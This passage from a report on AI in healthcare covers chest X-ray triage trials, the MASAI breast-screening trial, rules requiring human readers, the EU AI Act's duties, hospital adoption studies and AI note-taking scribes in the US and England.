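|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The typical report came 13 hours sooner, which is about 1% of a 53-day wait for a scan. Prioritising an X-ray for reporting does little for a patient who then waits much longer for a CT. NHS guidance calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the median wait for a chest CT in April 2025 was 15 days.

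Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to sort X-rays requested by GPs, although sorting was one of the main reasons the networks had bought it. The trial did not cover emergency departments, where a few hours can matter more, such as for a patient with a collapsed lung. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which tests and treatments are worth using, considers the evidence insufficient to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays. Doubts about the software's value were therefore reasonable, even if they caused little of the delay.

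In the second phase of the University College London evaluation, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, where the researchers could measure this. After introducing the software, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. Overall costs were lower than just before its introduction, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

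In June 2026 the government nevertheless announced £20 million to extend the X-ray software to every trust by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, reports that half of England's trusts use the technology. The 66 funded trusts make up 53%, so most of those that started late are probably now using it, unless the figure counts every trust that received money. The announcement also credits the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million patients. LungIMPACT's results support the claim of faster reports, but not of faster cancer diagnoses. The government also says scans take an average of four days to analyse, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously", but an average cannot be fairly compared with a figure for the most complex cases.

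### Radiographers who report X-rays

An earlier trial by some of the LungIMPACT researchers, radioX, changed the staff's routine instead. Under its protocol, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of chest X-rays from general practice* (Woznitza, Devaraj and colleagues, 2017), a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days when staff reported the X-ray after the patient had left. The trial was smaller than LungIMPACT, so the size of the benefit is less certain, but the benefit was far larger than any found with the sorting software.

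Reporting X-rays in the UK is not reserved for doctors, and some radiographers complete postgraduate training and write the formal reports themselves. Seven of the ten networks planned for both radiologists and radiographers to review images with the AI. The software could in principle help reporting radiographers choose which patients to keep for an immediate CT scan. LungIMPACT allowed immediate review, but only 172 of its 13,347 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray, split about equally between days with and without AI sorting. More same-day scans would require a trained reader and a free scanner while the patient is still in the building.

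The management researcher Aristidou (2026) argues in *Reconfiguring work* that automating one task changes the tasks around it and can shift responsibility from radiologists to radiographers and others. This shift requires training, but when Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 322 radiographers and students across the UK for *R-AI-diographers*, about 71% had no formal education in AI. Respondents ranked such education as the top priority for preparing to work with the technology. Some 61% were optimistic about AI's effect on their careers and roles, and 81% did not expect it to replace them. Their main worry was losing skills by relying on it.

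The survey measured expectations rather than experience, because it took place in summer 2023, before the funded trusts had started using their tools, and 57% of respondents had never knowingly used AI. The researchers recruited through social media, professional contacts and an imaging conference, which probably attracted people more interested in AI than average.

Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026), in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where hospitals had not yet adopted AI for diagnosing lung cancer. The only radiographer interviewed feared that having a scan might one day resemble using a passport photo booth, with an automated voice and no radiographer. Only clinicians raised worries about jobs. Both groups wanted strong quality checks. Interviewees also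 suspected that speeding up one part of the process would create a bottleneck in another, as happened in LungIMPACT.

Using the software seems to reduce these fears for many staff, though not all. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) describes an NHS hospital service where some staff were initially worried about jobs. Some became more engaged as they used the software, while others refused to interact with it. Interviewees believed that it had shortened the wait for a CT scan. LungIMPACT's results are a reason to be cautious about such impressions, because staff remember the patient who was scanned within days but cannot know how long that patient would have waited without the software.

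### Why a person must read every X-ray

The *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, in force since February 2018, are meant to protect patients from harmful or needless radiation. They require hospitals to have a procedure for evaluating every exposure and recording the result, such as University Hospitals Birmingham's *IR(ME)R Procedure 10* (2023). A clinical evaluation covers what the image means for the patient as well as what it shows. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the X-ray looks normal.

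The UK government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* treats interpretation software as optional equipment that "cannot be used autonomously". Only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation, according to the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*. This human-reader rule requires a qualified person to interpret an image whatever the software's output. It applies to X-rays and CT scans, including the mammograms used in breast screening, but not to retinal photographs or ultrasound, which involve no ionising radiation.

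The rule did not delay the AI Diagnostic Fund's projects, because the trusts had bought decision support. But it limited how much work the software could save, much as the on-site rule did for Sedasys. A person still has to read every X-ray in full and then check the AI's findings.

The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash and colleagues examine a proposal that could reduce radiologists' workload by letting software report normal chest X-rays by itself and send the rest to a person. One product, made by Oxipit, already has European approval to do this. In studies with the software set to miss fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, it correctly cleared between 28% and 67% of normal ones. People would still have to read the other normal X-rays, so the amount of work saved could vary a lot between hospitals.

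LungIMPACT gives some idea of what the human reader adds. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, 450 had X-rays that both the software and the human reader had reported as abnormal. Only the software reported an abnormality in 53 cases, only the human did in 22, and neither did in 33. Either reader could have flagged something other than the cancer, but dropping either one would still have lost some possible warnings. The trial's software was not set up for autonomous use, and a more cautious setting would probably have missed fewer cancers. The figures favour using both readers, which improves safety but does not save labour.

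Other obstacles would remain even if the radiation rules changed. UK data protection law would give patients a right to refuse a significant decision made entirely by software, so hospitals would need a separate route for those who opted out. Nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the trust would be liable for a missed disease. Hospitals would also lose the human reports they now use to check the software, though radiologists could read a random sample of the images it had cleared. Trainees would see fewer normal X-rays, which they need to learn what normal looks like. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

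In February 2026 the professional bodies for radiologists, radiographers and medical physicists issued a joint statement that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". The Royal College of Radiologists also calls for a properly trained and funded workforce in *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*. These bodies' members have an obvious interest in keeping the human-reader rule, but the professions are not united against changing it. Nash and colleagues, most of whom work in hospital radiology or university research, want the colleges, regulators, companies and patients to agree on the safety standards that would justify amending the rule.

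## AI in breast screening and the European rules on readers and staff training

A person has to read every chest X-ray in England, so software cannot replace that reader. Most European breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram (breast X-ray), so AI could do one of the readings and a person would still see every image.

In double reading, two readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether a mammogram looks suspicious. If they disagree, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme pays for about 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer. Many countries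 are also short of breast radiologists.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI program Transpara.

Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

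Radiologists could see the risk score while they read. Lång and colleagues hoped this would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms over low-risk ones.

The table shows how well the scores separated the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score 0.8% of them.

| Risk score | Human readers | Share of women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
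|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 76% | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 16% | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 7% | 208 | 14 |

The radiographers who took the mammograms did not know which group a woman was in, so their work barely changed. The hospital's picture archive needed separate worklists for single and double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The unit also had to keep double reading as a fallback, because software failures left 342 examinations in the full AI group without an analysis.

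### More cancers found at screening

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the results for all the women. AI-supported reading found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), and double reading found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, with almost no difference in false positives. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group.

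Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. This is most likely with low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, about half of them high grade, and the other 53 were invasive and mostly small.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group.

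The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial is good evidence that removing most second readings did not make screening much worse, but weak evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

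Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the formula counts every cancer found at screening as a success, even one that would never cause illness. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so, apart from chance, the other 65 or so probably had undetected counterparts in the double-reading group. Some of those will show up at a later screening, and earlier treatment might have helped. Others may never cause illness. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these cases, because if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward,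 its group should have fewer cancers left to find.

### Reader time for 100,000 women

The trial did not time its radiologists, but Lång and colleagues assume that each reads about 50 examinations an hour. The table applies that speed and the trial's rates to a programme that screens 100,000 women.

| Per 100,000 women | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 207,500 | 115,500 |
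| Reading time | 4,150 hours | 2,310 hours |
| Women recalled | 1,942 | 2,093 |
| Cancers found at screening | 496 | 637 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 |

The programme would save about 92,000 readings, or 1,840 hours. That is eleven and a half months' work for a radiologist who did nothing else. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. At that rate, the saving equals the yearly screening work of 8 to 26 readers.

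The programme could not just give every reader fewer mammograms, because readers need practice. At 3,500 readings each, double reading provides enough work for 59 readers and the AI arrangement enough for 33. Managers would have to decide who stops reading mammograms and what those people do instead.

The saving in hours is uncertain, because a radiologist reading alone might take longer over each image or move faster through images with low scores. About 150 more women would need further tests, which would take time from radiographers, nurses and laboratory staff, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The programme would also have to pay for the software.

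If a person reads every mammogram, this approach can save only about half the readings, and MASAI came close to that limit. Saving much more would mean leaving some images to the software alone. If nobody read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, a programme screening 100,000 women would save roughly another 76,000 readings. It would also miss about 15 cancers, based on the six that radiologists found in that group in MASAI. AuntMinnieEurope reports German simulations with a smaller total saving, up to 57%, if no human reads normal images.

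### Who has to read a mammogram

The European guidelines suggest double reading and suggest giving both readers AI support. They advise against replacing the two readers with one reader and AI. Both recommendations on AI are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The European Commission dates the decision on them to July 2023, long before MASAI's full results, and they were unchanged in July 2026. About 92% of the women in MASAI's AI group had scores that required only one human reader, so a programme that copied the trial would depart from the guidelines for most women. The guidelines are advisory, so a programme could do this where national rules allow.

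The best-documented changes are local. The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI in November 2021 to send low-risk mammograms to a single reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the region then found 17% more cancers, with 34% less reading work and 32% fewer false positives. The study behind these figures was not randomised, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. In Stockholm, Capio Sankt Göran hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023.

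National programmes have moved more slowly. Germany's required readings by two independent radiologists when *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examined the use of AI there. Alexander Katalinic, a German epidemiologist, has cited that study and MASAI to argue that programmes using AI can justifiably drop the second human reader.

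England is testing AI in breast screening before changing its routine. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a £10 million trial due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Serbian news report *Britanski zdravstveni servis zvanično uvodi veštačku inteligenciju u dijagnostici raka dojke* (2026) explains that AI will replace one of the two readers. A person will still read every mammogram, as UK radiation rules require.

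The United States is stricter about who reads mammograms but requires fewer readers. A federal statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires a physician certified in interpreting mammograms to read each one and sign a report. It does not require a second reader, and American clinics normally use only one reader. MASAI's method would save them almost no reading work because they have no routine second reading to remove. AI could still help the single reader find more cancers or work faster, but Congress would have to change the law before AI could replace that reader.

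The statute also excludes radiographers, whom the European guidelines allow to act as readers if they have specialised training. In the US, radiographers can take mammograms but cannot interpret them, however well trained they are. Like other scope-of-practice rules, this one protects both patients and the licence holders' work.

The eCFR's *Quality standards*, the detailed federal regulation, requires new readers to have 60 hours of education in mammography and to have read 240 examinations under supervision in the previous six months. They must then read at least 960 examinations every two years, about a seventh of the lowest volume the European guidelines suggest. Radiographers need 40 hours of training specific to mammography, including 25 supervised examinations. Readers and radiographers must both have eight hours' training before they work independently with a new type of mammography,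 but that requirement concerns how the image is made and does not appear to cover software that reads it.

### What the remaining reader contributes

MASAI provides some evidence for keeping a person involved. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the software put 490 in its highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. If the software had recalled all 490 automatically, another 301 women would have faced further tests, raising total recalls by 35%. A few of these women may have had cancers that the radiologists missed, but probably most did not.

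Radiologists also used information that the software did not have. Of the 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9, 114 were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme without human readers would need someone else to notice those reports and act on them.

Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to radiologists meets established legal requirements, while it is legally uncertain whether software may read alone. They also warn that readers who learn to trust the software may rely on it too much. That would weaken the case for a human reader, since a person who always agrees with the software's score makes screening more expensive but not much safer.

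Other Swedish researchers are more willing to remove readers. In a 2023 Stockholm study reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each did about as well as two radiologists. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, concluded that AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings in screening. Jessie Gommers, who led the 2026 MASAI analysis, said in comments carried by AJMC, a US health-care publisher, that its results may justify using AI to relieve radiologists but do not support replacing staff.

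The gap between them is partly because the studies tested different things. In MASAI a radiologist read every image, so the trial cannot show what happens without one. It was also limited to one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI product.

### Hinton's forecast, ten years on

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The Stockholm result suggests that he was nearly right about the narrow task of reading screening mammograms. But his statement was poor career advice, because the UK is still short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the EDITH trial will not remove the immediate need for more. In 2025 Hinton told *The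 New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Aristidou points out that people who make such forecasts mistake one task for the whole job. Radiologists also relate an image to the patient's history, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the report. Warnings of replacement can do harm by discouraging people from entering the profession.

As with chest X-rays, more automation would also leave trainees with fewer routine images to learn from. In the MASAI trial, only experienced radiologists did single readings, and most had gained their experience in a system with two readers. A programme that drops most second readings will have to keep some for teaching.

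### Device law and the AI Act

Two European Union laws apply to software like Transpara. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, covers the product. The manufacturer must show that the software is safe and performs as intended, and an independent body must also review most diagnostic software before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The instructions must state any special training that users need, but device approval does not ensure that a hospital gives its staff time for that training.

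The AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for organisations that use AI ("deployers"). Under the Act, AI is "high-risk" if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs independent review. Two of the Act's duties directly concern staff.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that supply AI and organisations that use it to take measures, as best they can, to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". What is sufficient depends on people's existing knowledge and on how they use the system. The duty is not limited to high-risk AI, so in a hospital it could cover a clerk who uses a scheduling program as well as a radiologist. The Act does not require a set number of training hours or an examination, whereas the American mammography rules specify exact hours but have no requirements specific to AI.

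The second duty, human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The manufacturer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

In a programme like MASAI, the overseer would be the radiologist. Competence would include knowing that a score of 1 to 7 means a low chance of cancer rather than none. Authority would mean being able to recall a woman with a low score, or not recall one with a high score, as the trial's radiologists did. Support would include enough time to examine the images properly. A hospital that used the AI to double the length of every reading list could fail to provide that support even if it trained its radiologists well.

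An amendment to the Act has given hospitals longer to prepare for the oversight duty. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of AI, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as software that prioritises emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, so the duties for mammogram software are delayed by one year.

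In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission also sought to replace employers' binding AI literacy duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Parliament and the member states then negotiated over the amendment, so the proposal is not a reliable guide to employers' current duties. The proposal left in place the training requirement for human oversight, which matters more for a screening unit because it concerns the people who make the decisions. Until 2028, however, training for mammogram readers will depend mainly on national rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the hospital itself.

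### How hospitals experience the rules

*Explaining the Slow Adoption of AI Innovations in Health Care* (Apell, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts connected with Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, one of Sweden's largest hospitals. It also reports a search for approved products, which found 343 AI devices with the CE mark, from 284 organisations. More than half of the devices were for radiology. The hospital had 58 AI projects under way, but little of this work had reached routine care.

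Interviewees named the Medical Device Regulation and data protection law as major obstacles, and said patient data was difficult to get. These obstacles most affect hospitals that develop their own AI. Many interviewees expected to buy products instead, and one thought this would "neatly overcome the legal barriers". Buying brought other problems, because staff wanted a place to test products before committing to them, and public procurement law required the hospital to specify in advance what it wanted from a technology it did not yet know well.

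One hospital had bought AI software for MRI scans and the software had proved useful, but staff had not fully introduced it because they lacked the time. By then, neither device approval nor payment was the obstacle. One interviewee said that the lower you are in the organisation, "the more occupied you are by daily problems".

This evidence has limits. The interviewees all had an interest in AI, and none were patients or legal specialists. The study's publication counts stop in 2021 and at least one interviewee described working during the pandemic, so it provides little evidence about the AI Act. It also treats a rise in newspaper articles about medical AI as a sign of public acceptance, although some of those articles may have been critical. But the European Commission's broader *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), prepared by consultants, also found that adoption was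 slow despite the products on the market, and that the obstacles were organisational and social as well as legal and technical.

*Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025), an Israeli paper, describes what happens once staff start using a tool. It was co-written by a researcher from Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health-care organisation, and draws on a continuing study of hospitals that follow FDA rules. Raz, Inbar and colleagues argue that regulators concentrate on approval and leave hospitals with no workable way to check the software afterwards. Developers often switch off a program's ability to learn once it is in use, because a changed program may need a new review. Doctors then become the software's quality testers, who have to find out for themselves where the "factory settings" produce too many alerts.

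That work requires skills that neither a general AI course nor the product's approval covers. Raz and colleagues want hospitals, manufacturers, patients' groups and independent auditors to share data on how tools perform, and they want training and certification for the work. Their article illustrates its argument with fieldwork but does not count how many hospitals work this way. It also predates much of the experience with the FDA's newer system of approving planned updates in advance, which may ease part of the problem.

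Raz and colleagues are sceptical of one European remedy, the demand for explainable AI. The Act requires manufacturers to give users enough information to interpret the output. Raz and colleagues also cite the Act's right for patients to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, but that right applies only to uses listed in the Act itself, so it would not normally cover mammogram software. In their view, busy clinicians often care more about whether a tool is accurate than about how it reached its answer. That could change if courts start to hold doctors responsible for following recommendations they cannot explain.

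The hospitals' existing routines also affected which functions staff used. Teams were more likely to let the AI raise alerts by itself where a formal protocol set out the steps, as with software that detects strokes on scans from intensive care. They were more reluctant in informal work and, for example, did not use a chat function that would have recorded doctors' consultations with one another.

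## AI note-taking in the United States and England

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread faster than most medical AI tools. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes a large US academic health system that switched one on for thousands of clinicians on a single date. By contrast, Kaiser took nearly two and a half years to bring its deterioration alerts to 19 hospitals. A scribe needs no camera, dark room or on-call nurse. The clinician who used to write the note still signs it, so work moves from one profession to another only where someone else took the notes before.

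### From conversation to note

The clinician tells the patient about the software and starts recording, often on a smartphone. The software may first filter out background noise and long silences, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The software then converts the speech into a transcript and may label who said what. A large language model turns the transcript into a note that follows a template. Some products also draft referral letters, suggest clinical codes or add information from the patient's record. The clinician has to read, correct and approve the draft before anyone relies on it.

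Mistakes can enter at each step. Suppose a man says his chest pain did not return after he rested, and his daughter, sitting further from the microphone, says it came back last night. The recording may miss what she says. The transcript may turn "did not" into "did", an error that clinicians have reported, according to *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026). The summary may leave out the second episode or include a symptom that nobody mentioned. Omissions are probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because everything left in the draft is correct. The clinician also has to say examination findings, such as a swollen ankle, aloud or add them afterwards, because the software works only from sound.

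*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs in August 2025, included 141 who used AI scribes. Of these, 55% thought the notes were better than standard ones, but 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most common when several people spoke, the history was complex or the consultation was not in English.

Checking a note also takes a different kind of attention from writing one. Derksen and colleagues point out that writing notes helps doctors reason about a case, so handing over the task could weaken their reasoning, which would not be reflected in the number of minutes saved.

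Healthwatch England, which represents users of health services, began researching scribes after patients reported mistakes in their records. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) reports that people preferred doctors to ask for consent before using a scribe. In the August 2025 survey, 63% of the GPs who used scribes routinely asked for consent, and no more than about a tenth of patients refused.

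### How many American hospitals have one

The best US count, in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), uses Epic's data on which health systems among its customers had installed or were installing a scribe in June 2025. These systems included 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, or 62.6%. That is 27% of all US hospitals, not counting any with scribes that use other records systems.

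The count includes every hospital in a health system that had started installing a scribe, so it overstates how many hospitals had a working one. It also does not measure how many clinicians used the scribes. Derksen and colleagues cite an American evaluation in which the most active 30% of users accounted for 90% of use.

A newer survey had similar results. The research firm Eliciting Insights questioned executives at 120 US health systems in 2026, and 68% reported using AI for clinical notes (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). This was the most common use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025.

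### Minutes saved and burnout

Two randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* tested whether AI scribes help the people who use them. The first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX, to Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months and covered 72,000 patient visits.

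Physicians with Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on notes than the usual-care group, but UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports no such saving for DAX. Both products improved physicians' scores on a questionnaire about burnout and working life, by 2.83 points with DAX (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.37) and 2.69 with Nabla (1.14 to 4.23), according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. DAX users felt better without a clear saving in time, perhaps because they could listen to the patient instead of typing. But physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who get a tool they wanted may rate their work more favorably for a while.

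The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller but measured a larger time saving. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a US site on research methods, reports that 66 practitioners received the scribe in random order over 24 weeks, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Practitioners were less exhausted and felt less detached from other people at work. Their sense of professional fulfilment rose slightly, but this could have been due to chance. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the software company did not pay for the trial. The university's hospital, which bought the licences, was one of the funders.

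A larger observational study, published in *JAMA* in 2026, covered about 1,800 clinicians at five academic medical centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, scribe users spent 16 minutes less on documentation and 13.4 minutes less in the records system overall. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* notes that clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. They may have used it more because it suited their work, so requiring everyone to use it might not produce the same saving.

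The smallest figure comes from the largest programme. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors work in Kaiser's Northern California hospitals, estimated that scribes had saved 15,791 hours over more than 2.5 million visits. That comes to about 23 seconds a visit:

15,791 × 3,600 / 2,500,000 = 22.7 seconds

By contrast, *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians who saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. Small groups of early users tend to be enthusiasts, which may explain part of the gap.

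Most of the saved time did not go into seeing more patients. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports that clinicians in the *JAMA* study had 0.49 more visits a week. A clinician with 32 hours of patient care a week would save 64 minutes on documentation, and the additional visits would use about ten of those minutes if each visit took 20 minutes. British GPs told researchers for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* that they mainly used the time to rest and work less overtime, although policymakers had hoped for more appointments.

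### England's device rule and its reversal

American companies generally sell AI scribes as administrative software, without FDA authorisation. The law that exempts some decision support from device regulation also exempts software that only provides administrative support.

NHS England began with a stricter approach. Its April 2025 guidance encouraged clinicians to use scribes, but treated products that used generative AI to summarise consultations as potential medical devices that needed registration, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* explains. In a June 2025 letter, its national chief clinical information officer told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

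According to Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents GPs, the letter required the product to have Class I medical device status and the practice to assess clinical safety and data protection before using it. Whoever used a non-compliant product would be liable. Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reported that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, advised GPs to pause their use of scribes unless they had made these checks.

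Class I is the lowest-risk category of medical device. Manufacturers must register Class I devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an independent body. Even so, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, and companies explicitly claimed Class I status for only nine of them.

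NHS England opened a registry of suppliers in January 2026 to make choosing one easier. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete. Entry at first required Class I registration.

The MHRA then removed most of the need for that registration. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud. A scribe becomes a medical device if it proposes diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself.

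Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends as much on its maker's claims as on the software. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The same product would not be a device without such a claim.

The Royal College of Physicians objected to this in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The College argues that summarising requires judging what matters, so a scribe can influence a diagnosis without suggesting one. It also expects more of the blame for errors to fall on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. The industry body techUK welcomed the clearer rules in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

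The physicians' point about summaries is good, because leaving out last night's chest pain could change the patient's treatment. But Class I registration did not require independent testing for omissions, so patients probably lost less protection than the dispute suggests. Hospitals must still assess safety and data protection, train staff and make sure users review every output. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA also ask hospitals to check whether an update has made a scribe a medical device.

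### GPs who did not wait

Many GPs used scribes while the stricter rule was in force. The June 2025 letter included a complaint that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*.

Estimates of how many GPs used AI scribes vary widely. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 UK GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using one. In the survey of 1,003 GPs about a month earlier, only 14% were. The Nuffield Trust's survey of 2,108 GPs supports the lower figure. In it, 28% used some kind of AI, and 57% of those used it for notes, which is about 16% of all respondents. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample had too many young and male GPs. Weighting the answers for sex and job role did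 not lower the estimate, but it could not correct for respondents' interest in technology.

Adoption was mostly informal. In Derksen's survey, 63% of current users had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% had one that their practice had commissioned. GPs named 34 different products.

Some of them may have been following the rules. The most popular scribe was Heidi, whose maker says it meets NHS requirements. But a GP who brought in a compliant product without the practice's safety and data checks would still have broken the rules. Of 216 current users who described how they used the software, 20 went beyond note-taking and used it for help with clinical decisions, such as identifying possible diagnoses.

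Few people said they stopped because of the letter. Of 136 former users, 12 gave an official request to stop as a reason. More cited a lack of support from their practice (44), worries about liability (38) or the product no longer being available (24). The letter may have contributed to all three, so it could have indirectly led more than 12 people to stop.

### How much the rules explain

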